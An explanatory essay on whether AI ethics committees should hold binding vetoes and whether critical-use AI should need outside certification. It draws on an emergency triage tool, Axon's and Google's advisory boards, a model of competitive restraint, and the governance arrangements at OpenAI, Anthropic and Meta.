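# Binding ethics committees and certification before AI is used in critical applications

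## What a veto and a certificate are

Two proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would make safety a condition of using a system. In the first, an ethics or safety committee can stop a development project or the release of a finished system. In the second, a hospital, police force, railway or power company may give critical work only to AI systems that an outside body has certified. Either way, someone other than the team that built the system or the manager who wants to buy it must approve it before people come to depend on it. Partial versions of both already exist. Some hospitals have committees that approve algorithms, and the European Union's AI law includes a form of assessment before use.

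A critical application is a use in which failure can kill, injure, or deprive people of liberty, livelihood or essential services. The EU AI Act's *Annex III*, an official list of uses that EU law treats as high-risk, comes close to this definition. It includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, credit scoring, police tools for weighing evidence, and triage systems for emergency patients. The list is broader in places, as it also covers software that monitors students for cheating in exams. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. A July 2026 timetable from Validaitor, an AI compliance vendor, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for those on emergency triage.

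### One tool, from development to daily use

Suppose a company builds software for emergency departments. A nurse enters a new patient's complaint, age, pulse and blood pressure, and the software moves the patient up or down the queue. It is meant to get the sickest people to a doctor sooner, but an error could leave someone with sepsis in the waiting room under a low score. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, cite analyses of sepsis and risk-scoring algorithms in which models trained on skewed records may underestimate risk in non-white patients, leading to fewer alerts and slower escalation of care.

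Researchers have tested tools similar to this one. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* compares a model's predictions with those nurses made at triage about which patients would need admission. The study took place in September and October 2024 in the six emergency departments of New York's Mount Sinai Health System, which see about 500,000 patients a year.

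The earliest chance to refuse a project comes before there is anything to test, when the company's managers decide whether to build a ranking tool, whose records to build it from, and what kind of hospital it is for. If the company has an ethics committee with power over projects, the committee can stop the work at this stage, before much money has been spent.

Once a prototype exists, the developers run it on old records. Studying it on new patients is research on people, so a research ethics board reviews it; the board at Mount Sinai's medical school approved the admission study. Hospitals can add further checks. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a review, reports that Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, divides the life of a clinical algorithm into four phases with checkpoints. Development is followed by a "silent evaluation", in which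 the model scores patients as they arrive but clinicians do not act on the scores. A bad result gives Duke a reason to hold the tool back before it affects any patient's care.

The tool may be subject to regulation before the company can sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but the law exempts certain programs that help clinicians make decisions if the clinician can check the basis of each recommendation. The FDA's January 2026 guidance treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as outside this exemption because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check. People also rely more on a machine's suggestion when a decision is urgent. The FDA may not regulate a program that predicts a heart attack or stroke over a longer period, but it does regulate one that predicts either within the next 24 hours.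 An emergency ranking tool would almost certainly be regulated. It still might not be fully examined before sale, since some devices need only a notification and others don't need even that. Joyce and colleagues add that many administrative and documentation tools are outside the FDA's authority.

Next the hospital decides whether to adopt the tool. Joyce and colleagues recommend splitting the job between a deployment team, whose members know the emergency department's work and the software, and a governance team of different people, if possible. The deployment team submits a file stating what the tool is for, the risks the team knows of and how severe and likely each is, how the tool performed in tests (ideally on the hospital's own patients), and who is responsible for it. The governance team accepts the plan, asks for more information or proposes changes, and reports to the hospital's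 AI governance body.

The last chances to refuse the tool come when it is in daily use. The file should include thresholds for errors and for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practices change, and a plan for pausing the tool when it crosses one. Vendor updates may also require another review. By this time a refusal is disruptive, because nurses have arranged their work around the ranking. Joyce and colleagues therefore want the hospital to prepare a substitute way of working before the tool goes live, so that care can continue smoothly if it is switched off.

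### Advice, refusal and override

Someone could say no at every one of these points without anyone holding a veto, because a review can be merely advisory, meaning that the decision-maker is free to disregard its conclusion. The head of the emergency department, for example, might listen to the governance team and go ahead anyway. Much hospital review seems to be of this kind. Duke-Margolis (2024), a health policy institute at Duke University, urges decision-makers to take the recommendations of AI governance bodies seriously, but says final decisions on purchase and use rest with senior executives or the managers of individual departments. At Bryan Health, another hospital group, five specialist workgroups each ask 12 questions about a proposed tool. As Joyce and colleagues describe it, the team installing the tool then receives a combined risk profile, which helps the team prevent problems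 but is not a permission to proceed.

In binding review, a refusal stops the project unless a stated override or appeal procedure reverses it. Duke Health's committee for clinical algorithms looks closer to this. According to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* (2022), it "reviews, approves, and manages" predictive models meant for patient care. But the word "approves" leaves unclear whether a department may use a model that the committee has rejected, and who could allow it.

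A veto is a formal power to stop a project or release, and the people in charge cannot lawfully ignore it. A committee with a veto over the triage tool can block it but cannot order the company to build a better one. Deployment means putting a system to use, whether for customers or inside the company that built it, so a veto over sales alone leaves the company free to use the system itself.

An override is a stated procedure by which someone else can reverse the committee's refusal. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the example of a contract that could let an AI company's board of directors reverse an ethics board decision if the directors reach the same voting majority. If two-thirds of the ethics board voted against a release, two-thirds of the directors would have to vote to reverse that decision. The review is still binding under such an override,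 because the directors can reverse it only by voting to do so, by a margin set in advance. If the chief executive can proceed despite a refusal, the review is only advisory, even if the charter calls it binding.

The legal force behind "cannot lawfully ignore" also varies. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can still disobey an ethics board that binds it by contract, and that the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. A statute can impose heavier penalties. Members of a purely advisory board can apply pressure by publishing their objections or resigning, and this may well work, but it gives them no right to stop anything.

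### What a certifier does

The vocabulary of certification is older than AI and fairly settled. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from two international standards bodies, defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". It can cover a product, a process, a person or an organisation. Who does the demonstrating matters most. When the triage tool's vendor states that its own product meets a standard, it is making a declaration. When the hospital tests the tool before buying it, the hospital acts as a second party because it has an interest as a user. Certification is a written statement by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. If a consultant acts for the vendor and under its control, ISO/IEC still class the work as the vendor's own.

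In the EU, a "conformity assessment" is a check, by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets legal requirements. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the phrase "has passed a conformity assessment" whether anyone but the vendor has checked the product. An outside body that a member state has authorised to do these assessments is called a notified body.

Accreditation is official recognition that an assessor is competent and independent enough to certify others. The accreditor examines the certifier, not the triage tool. Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification?* (2021) by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), a federation of accreditors that closed in January 2026. Many certifiers seek it to show their competence, but a certificate can still come from a body that nobody has examined.

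A certificate determines whether a hospital can use a product only if a law or the buyer's policy forbids use without one. In ISO/IEC's terms, the assurance a certificate conveys does not "of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". The certification proposal adds a rule against uncertified use. The issuing body can suspend a certificate temporarily or withdraw it permanently, for instance because the product no longer meets the requirements, and under that rule the hospital would then have to stop using the tool.

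### Judging a case and checking against a standard

A certifier checks a system against existing requirements. For the triage tool, a standard might require that it catch a stated share of critically ill patients in every age group, on records the vendor has never seen, and the certifier tests whether it does. A committee starts from the case in front of it. Its members can ask about missed patients too, but also why the hospital wants the tool, whether nurses on a crowded night shift will dare to contradict it, and whether anyone should rank patients this way at all. The last question falls outside an audit, because a standard for triage tools is written on the assumption that they will be used.

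Developers can read a standard in advance and build to it, and two competent certifiers should reach the same answer. But certification misses hazards that the standard's drafters never thought of. A committee has some chance of noticing them because it can use its own judgment. That freedom also allows one hospital's committee to reject a tool that another across town accepts, and the vendor can hardly predict either decision. Both methods can wrongly let a system through (a false approval) or wrongly stop one (a false block).

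In practice the distinction is less clear. ISO/IEC allow both general and detailed requirements, and let inspectors use professional judgement to apply the general ones. If a standard requires only that the remaining risk to patients be "acceptable", the certifier faces much the same question as a committee but has less of a mandate to answer it.

Both proposals borrow from older institutions. A research ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, reviews the plan for a study on human subjects and decides whether the study may begin. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's ethics board could review AI releases in a similar way, but consider more than the protection of research subjects. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft design against published airworthiness rules before the aircraft carries passengers. Drug approval combines the two methods, since the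 regulator requires prescribed kinds of evidence and then weighs each drug's benefits against its harms.

### Models, systems and the companies that make them

An approval must also identify what is being approved, which is difficult with AI. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found that the boundary between "model" and "system" is poorly defined. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the structure that combines them), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Similarly, recital 97 of the EU AI Act treats models as essential components of systems but not as systems on their own. The European Commission considers that an AI agent, a program that carries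 out tasks with some independence, will usually count as a system because it has some form of interface.

In the triage tool, the model turns a patient's record into a score. The rest of the system fetches the record, sets the cut-off above which a patient moves ahead in the queue, and shows the nurse a list. A hospital can change who waits by moving the cut-off, without touching the model, so a certificate for the model alone would not cover that change.

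Two cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show why the distinction matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It held the developers at fault, rather than the underlying model, because it found that components they had added led the model to produce the material. In Italy in 2023, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. These changed the service, but the personal data may have remained embedded in the model.

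The problem grows with general-purpose models, since the same model can be the core of a triage tool, a tutoring program and a coding assistant. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A committee at a company that trains one has to judge it before anybody knows all the systems others will build on it. A certifier of critical applications examines a finished system with a definite use, but may know little about the model inside. Even in a hospital, the use can be hard to define. For broad-purpose tools, Joyce and colleagues make the deployment team responsible for defining a range of uses and testing the tool across that range.

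Approving a developer is different from approving a product. Certifiers regularly assess management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to control quality or information security, and the IAF treats this separately from certifying products or persons. A vendor with well-run procedures can still produce a triage tool that misses sepsis. But there is a case for assessing the organisation too, because a product certificate describes one version, and frequent software updates can change the risks. Checking how the vendor tests its updates gives some evidence about future versions, though less about any single version than a product certificate would.

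### Liability and disclosure

Liability applies after harm has occurred. If a low score leaves a patient untreated and she dies, her family can sue the hospital or the vendor, and a court can award damages. The prospect of paying may make both more careful beforehand, but neither needs prior approval. How much liability deters them depends on whether someone traces the harm to the tool, and Joyce and colleagues give reasons to expect that this will often fail. Patients mostly cannot see that AI is involved, and staff may attribute an error to something else or not report it. Prior approval avoids the need for a victim to prove the cause, but it relies on a reviewer to foresee the harm, whereas a court judges harm that has already happened.

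Disclosure duties apply earlier than liability, but they don't stop a system from being used either. They require a developer to tell buyers or the public certain facts, and buyers decide what to do with them. More than 96 per cent of American hospitals use health software certified under a federal programme, and the programme's rules now give them baseline information about the algorithms in that software. *Trust by Design*, an article on the trade site Health IT Answers, compares this information to a nutrition label, which lists what went into a model but not how the model behaves on a hospital's own patients six months after installation. A hospital that dislikes what it reads can decline to buy a triage tool, but another hospital can read the same label and still install it.

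## Why advisory review is said to be too weak

A company can read an advisory committee's objection and release its system anyway. Those who want committees to have binding power think this is too weak for dangerous systems. They argue that the developer collects the gains from a release, while much of the harm falls on other people. Some of that harm cannot be undone, so compensation or repair afterwards is not enough. Because companies often ignore advice that costs them money, they say, someone outside the commercial decision must be able to stop a release. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue along these lines about military uses of AI research. They propose committees whose refusals are binding, with triggers defined in advance, a right of appeal, and seats for the communities that would suffer from misuse.

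### Who gains, who is harmed, and what can be undone

Axon, the American company that makes Taser electroshock weapons and most police body cameras, shows how gains and harms can fall on different people. Its customers are police departments. The people its weapons shock and its cameras film buy nothing from it, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. The company's own AI ethics board insisted for years that Axon treat the community as its ultimate customer.

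However, harm to outsiders can also hurt the developer through lawsuits and lost contracts. When Axon proposed Taser-armed drones for schools, a shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, warned of litigation and damage to the company's reputation as well as harm to children. Outsiders can also benefit from a release. According to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Axon estimated that better handheld Tasers and remote-controlled drones together might avert up to 72 per cent of fatal police shootings. The company did not share the analysis behind that figure, but if even a small part of it is right, wrongly blocking these products would leave people outside the company to die in shootings that could have been averted. Unequal incentives are a good reason to distrust a developer's judgement of its own product, but they don't show that a committee would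 judge better. A committee that expects blame for deaths caused by a product it approved, but not for deaths that a blocked product would have prevented, is biased towards blocking.

How much of the harm can be reversed depends on how a system is released and used. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company offering a model through a programming interface can screen its customers and restrict access later. A company that publishes the model itself cannot recall the copies. A police department can switch off a faulty face-matching system in an afternoon, but it cannot undo a wrongly arrested man's night in a cell. This is a sound argument for deciding before release, but it leaves open who should decide, since a cautious chief executive could refuse at the same point as a committee.

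The argument for an outside veto depends heavily on the claim that companies disregard advice that would cost them money. Its supporters usually cite two failed advisory boards, one at Axon and one at Google.

### Axon's board

Axon's board consisted of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers, and for some years the company listened to it. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with getting Axon to keep facial recognition out of its products, withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, and support legislation to control licence plate readers. The members also knew that they were "advisory only" and had seen the company reject their advice before.

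The board spent more than a year considering a drone carrying a Taser. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against a narrow pilot study, in which police would have used the drone only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. Axon could still run the pilot, so the board also specified the controls it would need. On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced a much larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places in advance and surround them with cameras streaming in real time. The board had never considered this use, and Axon had broken its commitment to consult it. Barry Friedman, the chair, told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to go public first.

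Four days later, nine board members resigned. Schuett and colleagues say the board had eleven members, but the 8–4 vote implies twelve, the number The Markup gives. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that the company stopped the project as the members resigned.

The halt was temporary. In September 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council, led by one of its executive vice presidents, to look at a limited number of products a year. A year later The Markup found no public reports from the council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from the company's website. Axon had no Taser drone for sale, but it had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, and was still describing armed drones as an early concept worth exploring.

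A veto covering pilot studies would have blocked the narrow pilot, even under a two-thirds rule, since eight votes out of twelve is exactly two-thirds. The effect of a veto on the schools plan is harder to judge. A veto over development would have required Smith to get the board's approval before engineering began, but he could still have announced the idea, which he maintained the public needed to discuss. In the short run the result would have been the same, since publicity stopped the project within days.

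A veto might have mattered more for facial recognition, where Axon had followed the board's advice. In December 2025, Sentinel Colorado carried an Associated Press report that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon cameras that matched faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Roughly 50 officers wore the cameras, and analysts reviewed the matches later at the station. Smith called the trial early-stage field research and said the technology had become significantly more accurate since 2019. Friedman replied that Axon should publish its evaluations. He called a pilot "a great idea" but wanted it to include public debate and independent testing. A board with a veto could have withheld its consent until Axon published the evaluations, but Axon's advisory board had lost most of its members three years earlier and was in no position to request them.

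But a veto at Axon would have bound only Axon. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) describes drones from another company, Mithril Defense, that schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia planned to install for the new school year. Pilots in Texas fly them down corridors at up to 50 miles an hour. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that by October a high school in Deltona, Florida, had drones with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. The payload differs from a Taser, but the idea is close to the one Axon shelved. EFF, a digital rights group, concludes that whether American police arm their drones now depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on law, and those commitments can change. In June 2026 the head of Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, said the company had been wrong to suggest that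 it would stop the military from arming its drones. Five months later Axon agreed to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, in a $1.2 billion deal (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*).

### Google's council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which could only make recommendations, lasted nine days. The company announced it on 26 March 2019. Its eight members included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former diplomat and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), they would meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition, and Google would publish a summary.

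Google's AI ethics council failed because of a dispute over its members. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that within a week one person had declined to serve and Google staff had petitioned against another. On 4 April the company closed the council, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment". The first meeting had been due that month. Google had hardly had time to receive any advice, so the case is weak evidence that advisory review fails. Giving the council a veto would not have saved it and would probably have made the dispute worse, because staff would have objected more to a member who could stop their projects.

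Later events at Google are better evidence. In 2018, after protests over Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Department of Defense, the company let the contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. It dropped those promises in February 2025 (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025). In May 2026 the department named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks.

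Some Google researchers had tried to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts opposing it from inside the company, including over lunch with the senior Google scientist Jeff Dean. Others spoke to the BBC, and 王 (2026) relayed those interviews in Chinese in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*. The contract permits any lawful government purpose, but rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, said Google seemed to have little knowledge of how the Pentagon used its AI and no power to control or veto it. Google answered that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process and under its AI principles.

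A committee could have kept Google out of the agreement if it had a veto over contracts, but not if its veto covered only model releases, because the models were already in use elsewhere. Either way, the Pentagon would have had seven other suppliers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

### Ethics washing

Critics call it ethics washing when a company keeps principles or a board mainly for public relations. Google's council drew this suspicion from the start. MIT Technology Review (2019) wrote that the company hoped the group would help it through moral hazards "without press scandals, employee protests, or legal trouble". Motives are difficult to prove, however, and a company can want both good advice and good publicity. It is more useful to ask whether the company ever changed a decision on the board's advice when doing so meant giving something up. By that measure, Axon's board had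 real influence for several years, while Google's council was never tested.

Sahoo and colleagues describe a related danger, which they call ethics laundering, that can arise without bad faith. People inside an organisation document that they have duly considered a risk and come to feel that doing so has discharged their responsibility, although the decision is the same as it would have been without the documentation. If this is common, an advisory board could do some harm, because other staff relax, believing that somebody has dealt with the problem. Schuett and colleagues similarly worry that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board. Neither paper measures how often this happens.

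Evidence that companies ignore advice that would cost them money is limited, though the claim is often repeated. The well-known cases drew attention because they ended in public disputes, and nobody has counted the projects that companies quietly dropped after an adviser objected. The record at Axon and Google shows fairly clearly that a company can give up a product or contract under pressure and resume it some years later, when the objectors have lost their position or the public is no longer interested.

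### A model of ethics without a veto

Sahoo and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model of why review without a veto fails. Each organisation chooses a level of restraint, r, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If its competitors' average restraint is r̄, its payoff is

U = β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

The first term is the funding and advantage it gains by not holding back when others do. The second is the prestige of behaving ethically, and the third is the loss from restraint, which rises with the square of r. The default values are β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.6.

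Setting the slope to zero gives the organisation's best choice, r = (γ − βr̄)/2κ. If nobody else holds back, it chooses 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. The more the others hold back, the more it gains by taking the work they refuse, so it holds back less. When every organisation makes the same choice, restraint settles at γ/(2κ + β) = 0.3/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0.15.

Responsibility is also split among those who handle a piece of research, such as researchers, universities, funders and buyers. In the model, six actors each carry a sixth of the responsibility, and each actor after the first has a 0.95 chance of coordinating. The enforceable share is therefore 0.95⁵/6, or about 0.13.

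In the model, the proportion of harm prevented is the product of three numbers: the level of ethics documentation (from 0 to 1), the enforceable share and the level of restraint. Documentation is 0 by default, and review then prevents no harm. Setting it to 1, the best case for advisory review, gives 1 × 0.13 × 0.15, or about 0.02, so a fully documented organisation prevents about 2 per cent of the harm. Perceived responsibility also rises in step with documentation, so the organisation looks completely responsible while about 98 per cent of the harm still occurs.

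Adding a veto changes the result completely, but only because Sahoo and colleagues assume that it does, so the model illustrates the claim that vetoes work without supporting it. With a veto, they set the enforceable share to 1 and restraint to whatever level the veto requires. No equation derives either value from how a committee works. With full documentation, the veto prevents all the harm if the required level is 1 and none if it is 0, the listed default. A committee that a chief executive can bypass, or that sees only some of the projects, would have an enforceable share below 1. If the share and the required level were both 0.5, full documentation would prevent 25 per cent of the harm, which is still far more than 2 per cent, but 0.5 is a guess too. The harm equation also leaves out the harm from blocking projects wrongly. The list of parameters includes a benefit and a cost of enforced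 governance, but neither appears in the printed equations.

The equation for restraint is more informative because it shows how competition disadvantages organisations that hold back. If a rule bound all the organisations to the same level of restraint, their payoffs by this equation would be highest at about 0.39, and they would do better than under voluntary restraint at any common level up to about 0.64. They might therefore welcome a moderate rule that applied to everyone. By contrast, if an internal veto bound one of only two competitors to complete restraint, the other's best choice would fall from 0.15 to zero. Average restraint would still rise, to 0.5, but the competitor would take some of the work. The school drones and the Pentagon's eight suppliers fit this pattern, which favours an industry-wide rule over a veto in a single firm.

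Sahoo and colleagues also base their case on historical comparisons with nuclear inspections, research ethics boards and export controls. They acknowledge that researchers still need to document and analyse real veto decisions.

### The case for leaving review advisory

People may tell an adviser more if the adviser cannot block their project. Former members of Axon's board valued their view of what police vendors were "thinking about producing in the future", which they could pass on to legislators and the public. Schuett and colleagues note that an outside board depends on the information a company chooses to share, and that the company can withhold it, delay it or bury it in long documents. A company that fears a refusal has more reason to do so. Nobody seems to have tested whether a veto reduces candour. Axon's board had no veto, but that did not guarantee candour. The company discussed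 the narrow pilot with the board for a year and then went ahead with the schools announcement despite the members' pleas.

Publicity and resignations can also change what a company does. They stopped the Taser drones faster than most formal procedures could have, and staff protest helped to end Google's part in Maven. But a board can resign only once, and the company then picks its replacement. Speaking out is also risky. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that she was not supposed to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. There was no sign that month that the resignations had changed the Pentagon contract.

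In practice, insisting on a veto could also leave a company with no outside review at all, if the choice is between an advisory board and none. Schuett and colleagues think binding boards are probably more effective, but expect many companies to oppose them because such boards take power away from management. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, not on whether the company may release a model. OpenAI has since given a safety committee power over releases.

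Liability might discipline companies with less burden than either kind of board. A court examines only cases in which somebody was hurt, whereas a committee must examine every release, including the harmless ones, and delay them all to some extent. If a drone blinds a pupil in a school corridor, the cause is plain and the company can probably pay. Liability deters less when, as with the triage tool, nobody may trace the harm to the product, or when the damage exceeds the company's assets. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop", because a society decides through law what to forbid and require.

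## How a company committee gets the power to stop a release

A safety committee can stop a release only if someone with authority over the company has given it that power. A chief executive can grant it by an internal rule, a board of directors by a resolution, and the company itself by contract. Founders can give outsiders control through the company's ownership structure, and a public official can require a strong committee as a condition of an approval the company needs. The source of the power matters most when the company wants to ignore the committee's refusal, because it determines who can enforce the refusal, who can lawfully reverse it and who can later abolish the committee.

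### Employees who answer to the chief executive

The weakest form of committee is a team inside the company. In February 2025, days before Anthropic released its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff messaged chief executive Dario Amodei. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, they worried that without the right safeguards the model could help somebody create a bioweapon. They had to persuade him because the safety policy Anthropic had adopted four months earlier left such decisions to Amodei and one other officer, who would inform the board of directors but did not need its consent.

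OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Under its Preparedness Framework, a written procedure for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, a Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without waiting for the group.

Nobody outside the company can enforce an internal team's advice, and the chief executive can go ahead with a release despite it or abolish the team by reorganising the staff. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems more capable than people, less than a year after announcing it.

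A statute can give an internal procedure more force. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, lets the state penalise a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but the developer writes that framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that in May 2026 the company published a separate, narrower framework to comply with this law. The Safety Advisory Group's duty to judge thresholds and safeguards appears only in OpenAI's older framework, so the company could apparently drop the group without breaking the one that SB 53 enforces.

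### A committee of the board of directors

A committee of directors has stronger authority, because executives answer to the board. American company law lets a board delegate part of its authority to a few of its members. If the chief executive released a model against the committee's decision, the board could order him to withdraw it, or dismiss him. However, the full board can usually reverse the committee's decisions. It can also replace the members or dissolve the committee by an ordinary vote, unless the company's charter or an outside agreement prevents this.

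Directors of an ordinary company owe duties to the company and its shareholders. The shareholders normally elect the directors and can sue those who breach their duties, although courts seldom overrule a business decision that directors made carefully and in good faith. A safety committee can therefore defend refusing a release as a way to protect the company from lawsuits or a ruined reputation. A refusal is harder to defend if the release would be profitable and the harm would fall on strangers who will never trace it to the company.

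Clear legal authority can also fail in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to bring Altman back and replace most of the directors who had removed him. The dispute was not about a particular release, but a committee that blocks an important model could face the same pressure from employees, many of whom hold shares.

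### An outside body with a contract

A company can instead sign a contract with an outside ethics board and promise not to release a model that the board rejects. If the company breaks that promise, it faces at most the contract claim that Schuett and colleagues describe, and normally only the ethics board, or the legal entity behind it, can sue. The ethics board would have trouble proving a loss, because it loses no money when a dangerous model goes on sale. A careful contract would therefore set damages in advance or provide for a court order against the release. People whom the model later harms are not parties to the contract and usually cannot rely on it.

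The contract also determines whether anyone can override the ethics board, for example by a matching vote of the company's directors. The company may be able to abolish the board just by letting the contract expire.

Meta's Oversight Board has unusually elaborate protections against interference by the company. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board, so that it could not cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the board's members and a majority of the trustees. Meta therefore cannot simply close the board, but the trust's money runs down and the company decides whether to add more.

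The Oversight Board's binding power covers only individual posts. It can only make recommendations on Meta's general policies, and in January 2025 the company announced the end of its American fact-checking programme without going through the board. Meta's compliance on posts is weak evidence that an AI developer would obey a similar board about a release, because restoring a post does little harm to Meta's business, while a developer that withholds a frontier model may lose customers and months of its lead.

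### A trust that appoints directors

Anthropic gave outsiders the power to elect some of its directors, a number that rises in stages to a majority. They hold this power through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns a special class of shares and which the company described publicly in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their task is to keep it to its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

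The trust has no veto over a release. If the directors allow a dangerous one, the trustees can elect different directors, but by then people are already using the model. The threat of being replaced may influence directors well before that. The power to replace them works better against a board that is careless for years than against a single rushed, bad decision.

As a shareholder, the trust can go to court if the company refuses to seat the directors it has elected. In the 2023 design, however, a sufficiently large supermajority of the other shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, but it also lets investors remove the trust's control over them if enough of them agree.

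### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee combines several of these forms. It is a committee of directors, it has rights under a contract, and two states have made keeping it a condition of the company's restructuring.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Attorneys general supervise charities, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means everyone. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control.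 In October 2025 they let a revised plan go ahead in return for commitments from OpenAI.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out Jennings's terms. The committee stays with the nonprofit and oversees safety and security in developing and deploying models. It can require measures to mitigate a risk or stop a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

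That last power matters because thresholds cover only the hazards somebody has written down. The Preparedness Framework's critical levels, at which development would stop, cover biological and chemical research, cyberattacks and AI research. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who chairs the committee, sees its job more broadly. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he included the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. If a new chatbot stayed below every threshold but seemed likely to harm vulnerable users, the committee could still hold it back.

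Several parties could enforce a refusal by the committee. The nonprofit alone appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them, so it could replace a board that defied the committee. On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests, which removes much of the difficulty a safety committee faces in an ordinary company. The committee also has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain. If all this failed, the attorneys general could act on the broken commitments. Private citizens generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purposes, so this last resort depends on two elected officials being willing to take on a very large company.

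It is less clear who could override the committee. Neither Jennings's list nor the coalition's point-by-point account of the commitments includes a procedure for reversing a refusal. The nonprofit's directors defined the scope of the committee's authority in a written resolution, which the coalition wants OpenAI to publish along with the contract. Until OpenAI does, outsiders cannot tell whether the full nonprofit board may overrule the committee.

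Abolishing the committee would break the commitment to keep it. Delaware Attorney General Jennings is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which gives her time to object, but her list does not require her consent. A stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner, could also affect the arrangement. The coalition has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the listing.

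Formally, the committee has a veto over releases. Its power over earlier work is less clear. Jennings's terms cover oversight of development, but the strongest measure they include is halting a release, and they do not mention stopping a training run or an internal test. The contractual right might extend to these, depending on how the contract defines "safety and security".

### Two requests for delay

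Kolter told O'Brien that the 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The committee was formed in 2024, and Altman left it that year, which observers saw as a step towards independence. Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

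In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk brought over OpenAI's turn towards profit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its questions and requests for more data before the final review had delayed a model on many other occasions. He recalled no pushback when the committee used its authority.

This testimony is unusually good evidence because Kolter was under oath and in a position to know. It shows that a committee with formal power can slow a leading AI company's releases. The informal delays may be the more important finding, because when a model cannot be released until the committee finishes its review, any unanswered question delays the release, even if the committee never refuses anything.

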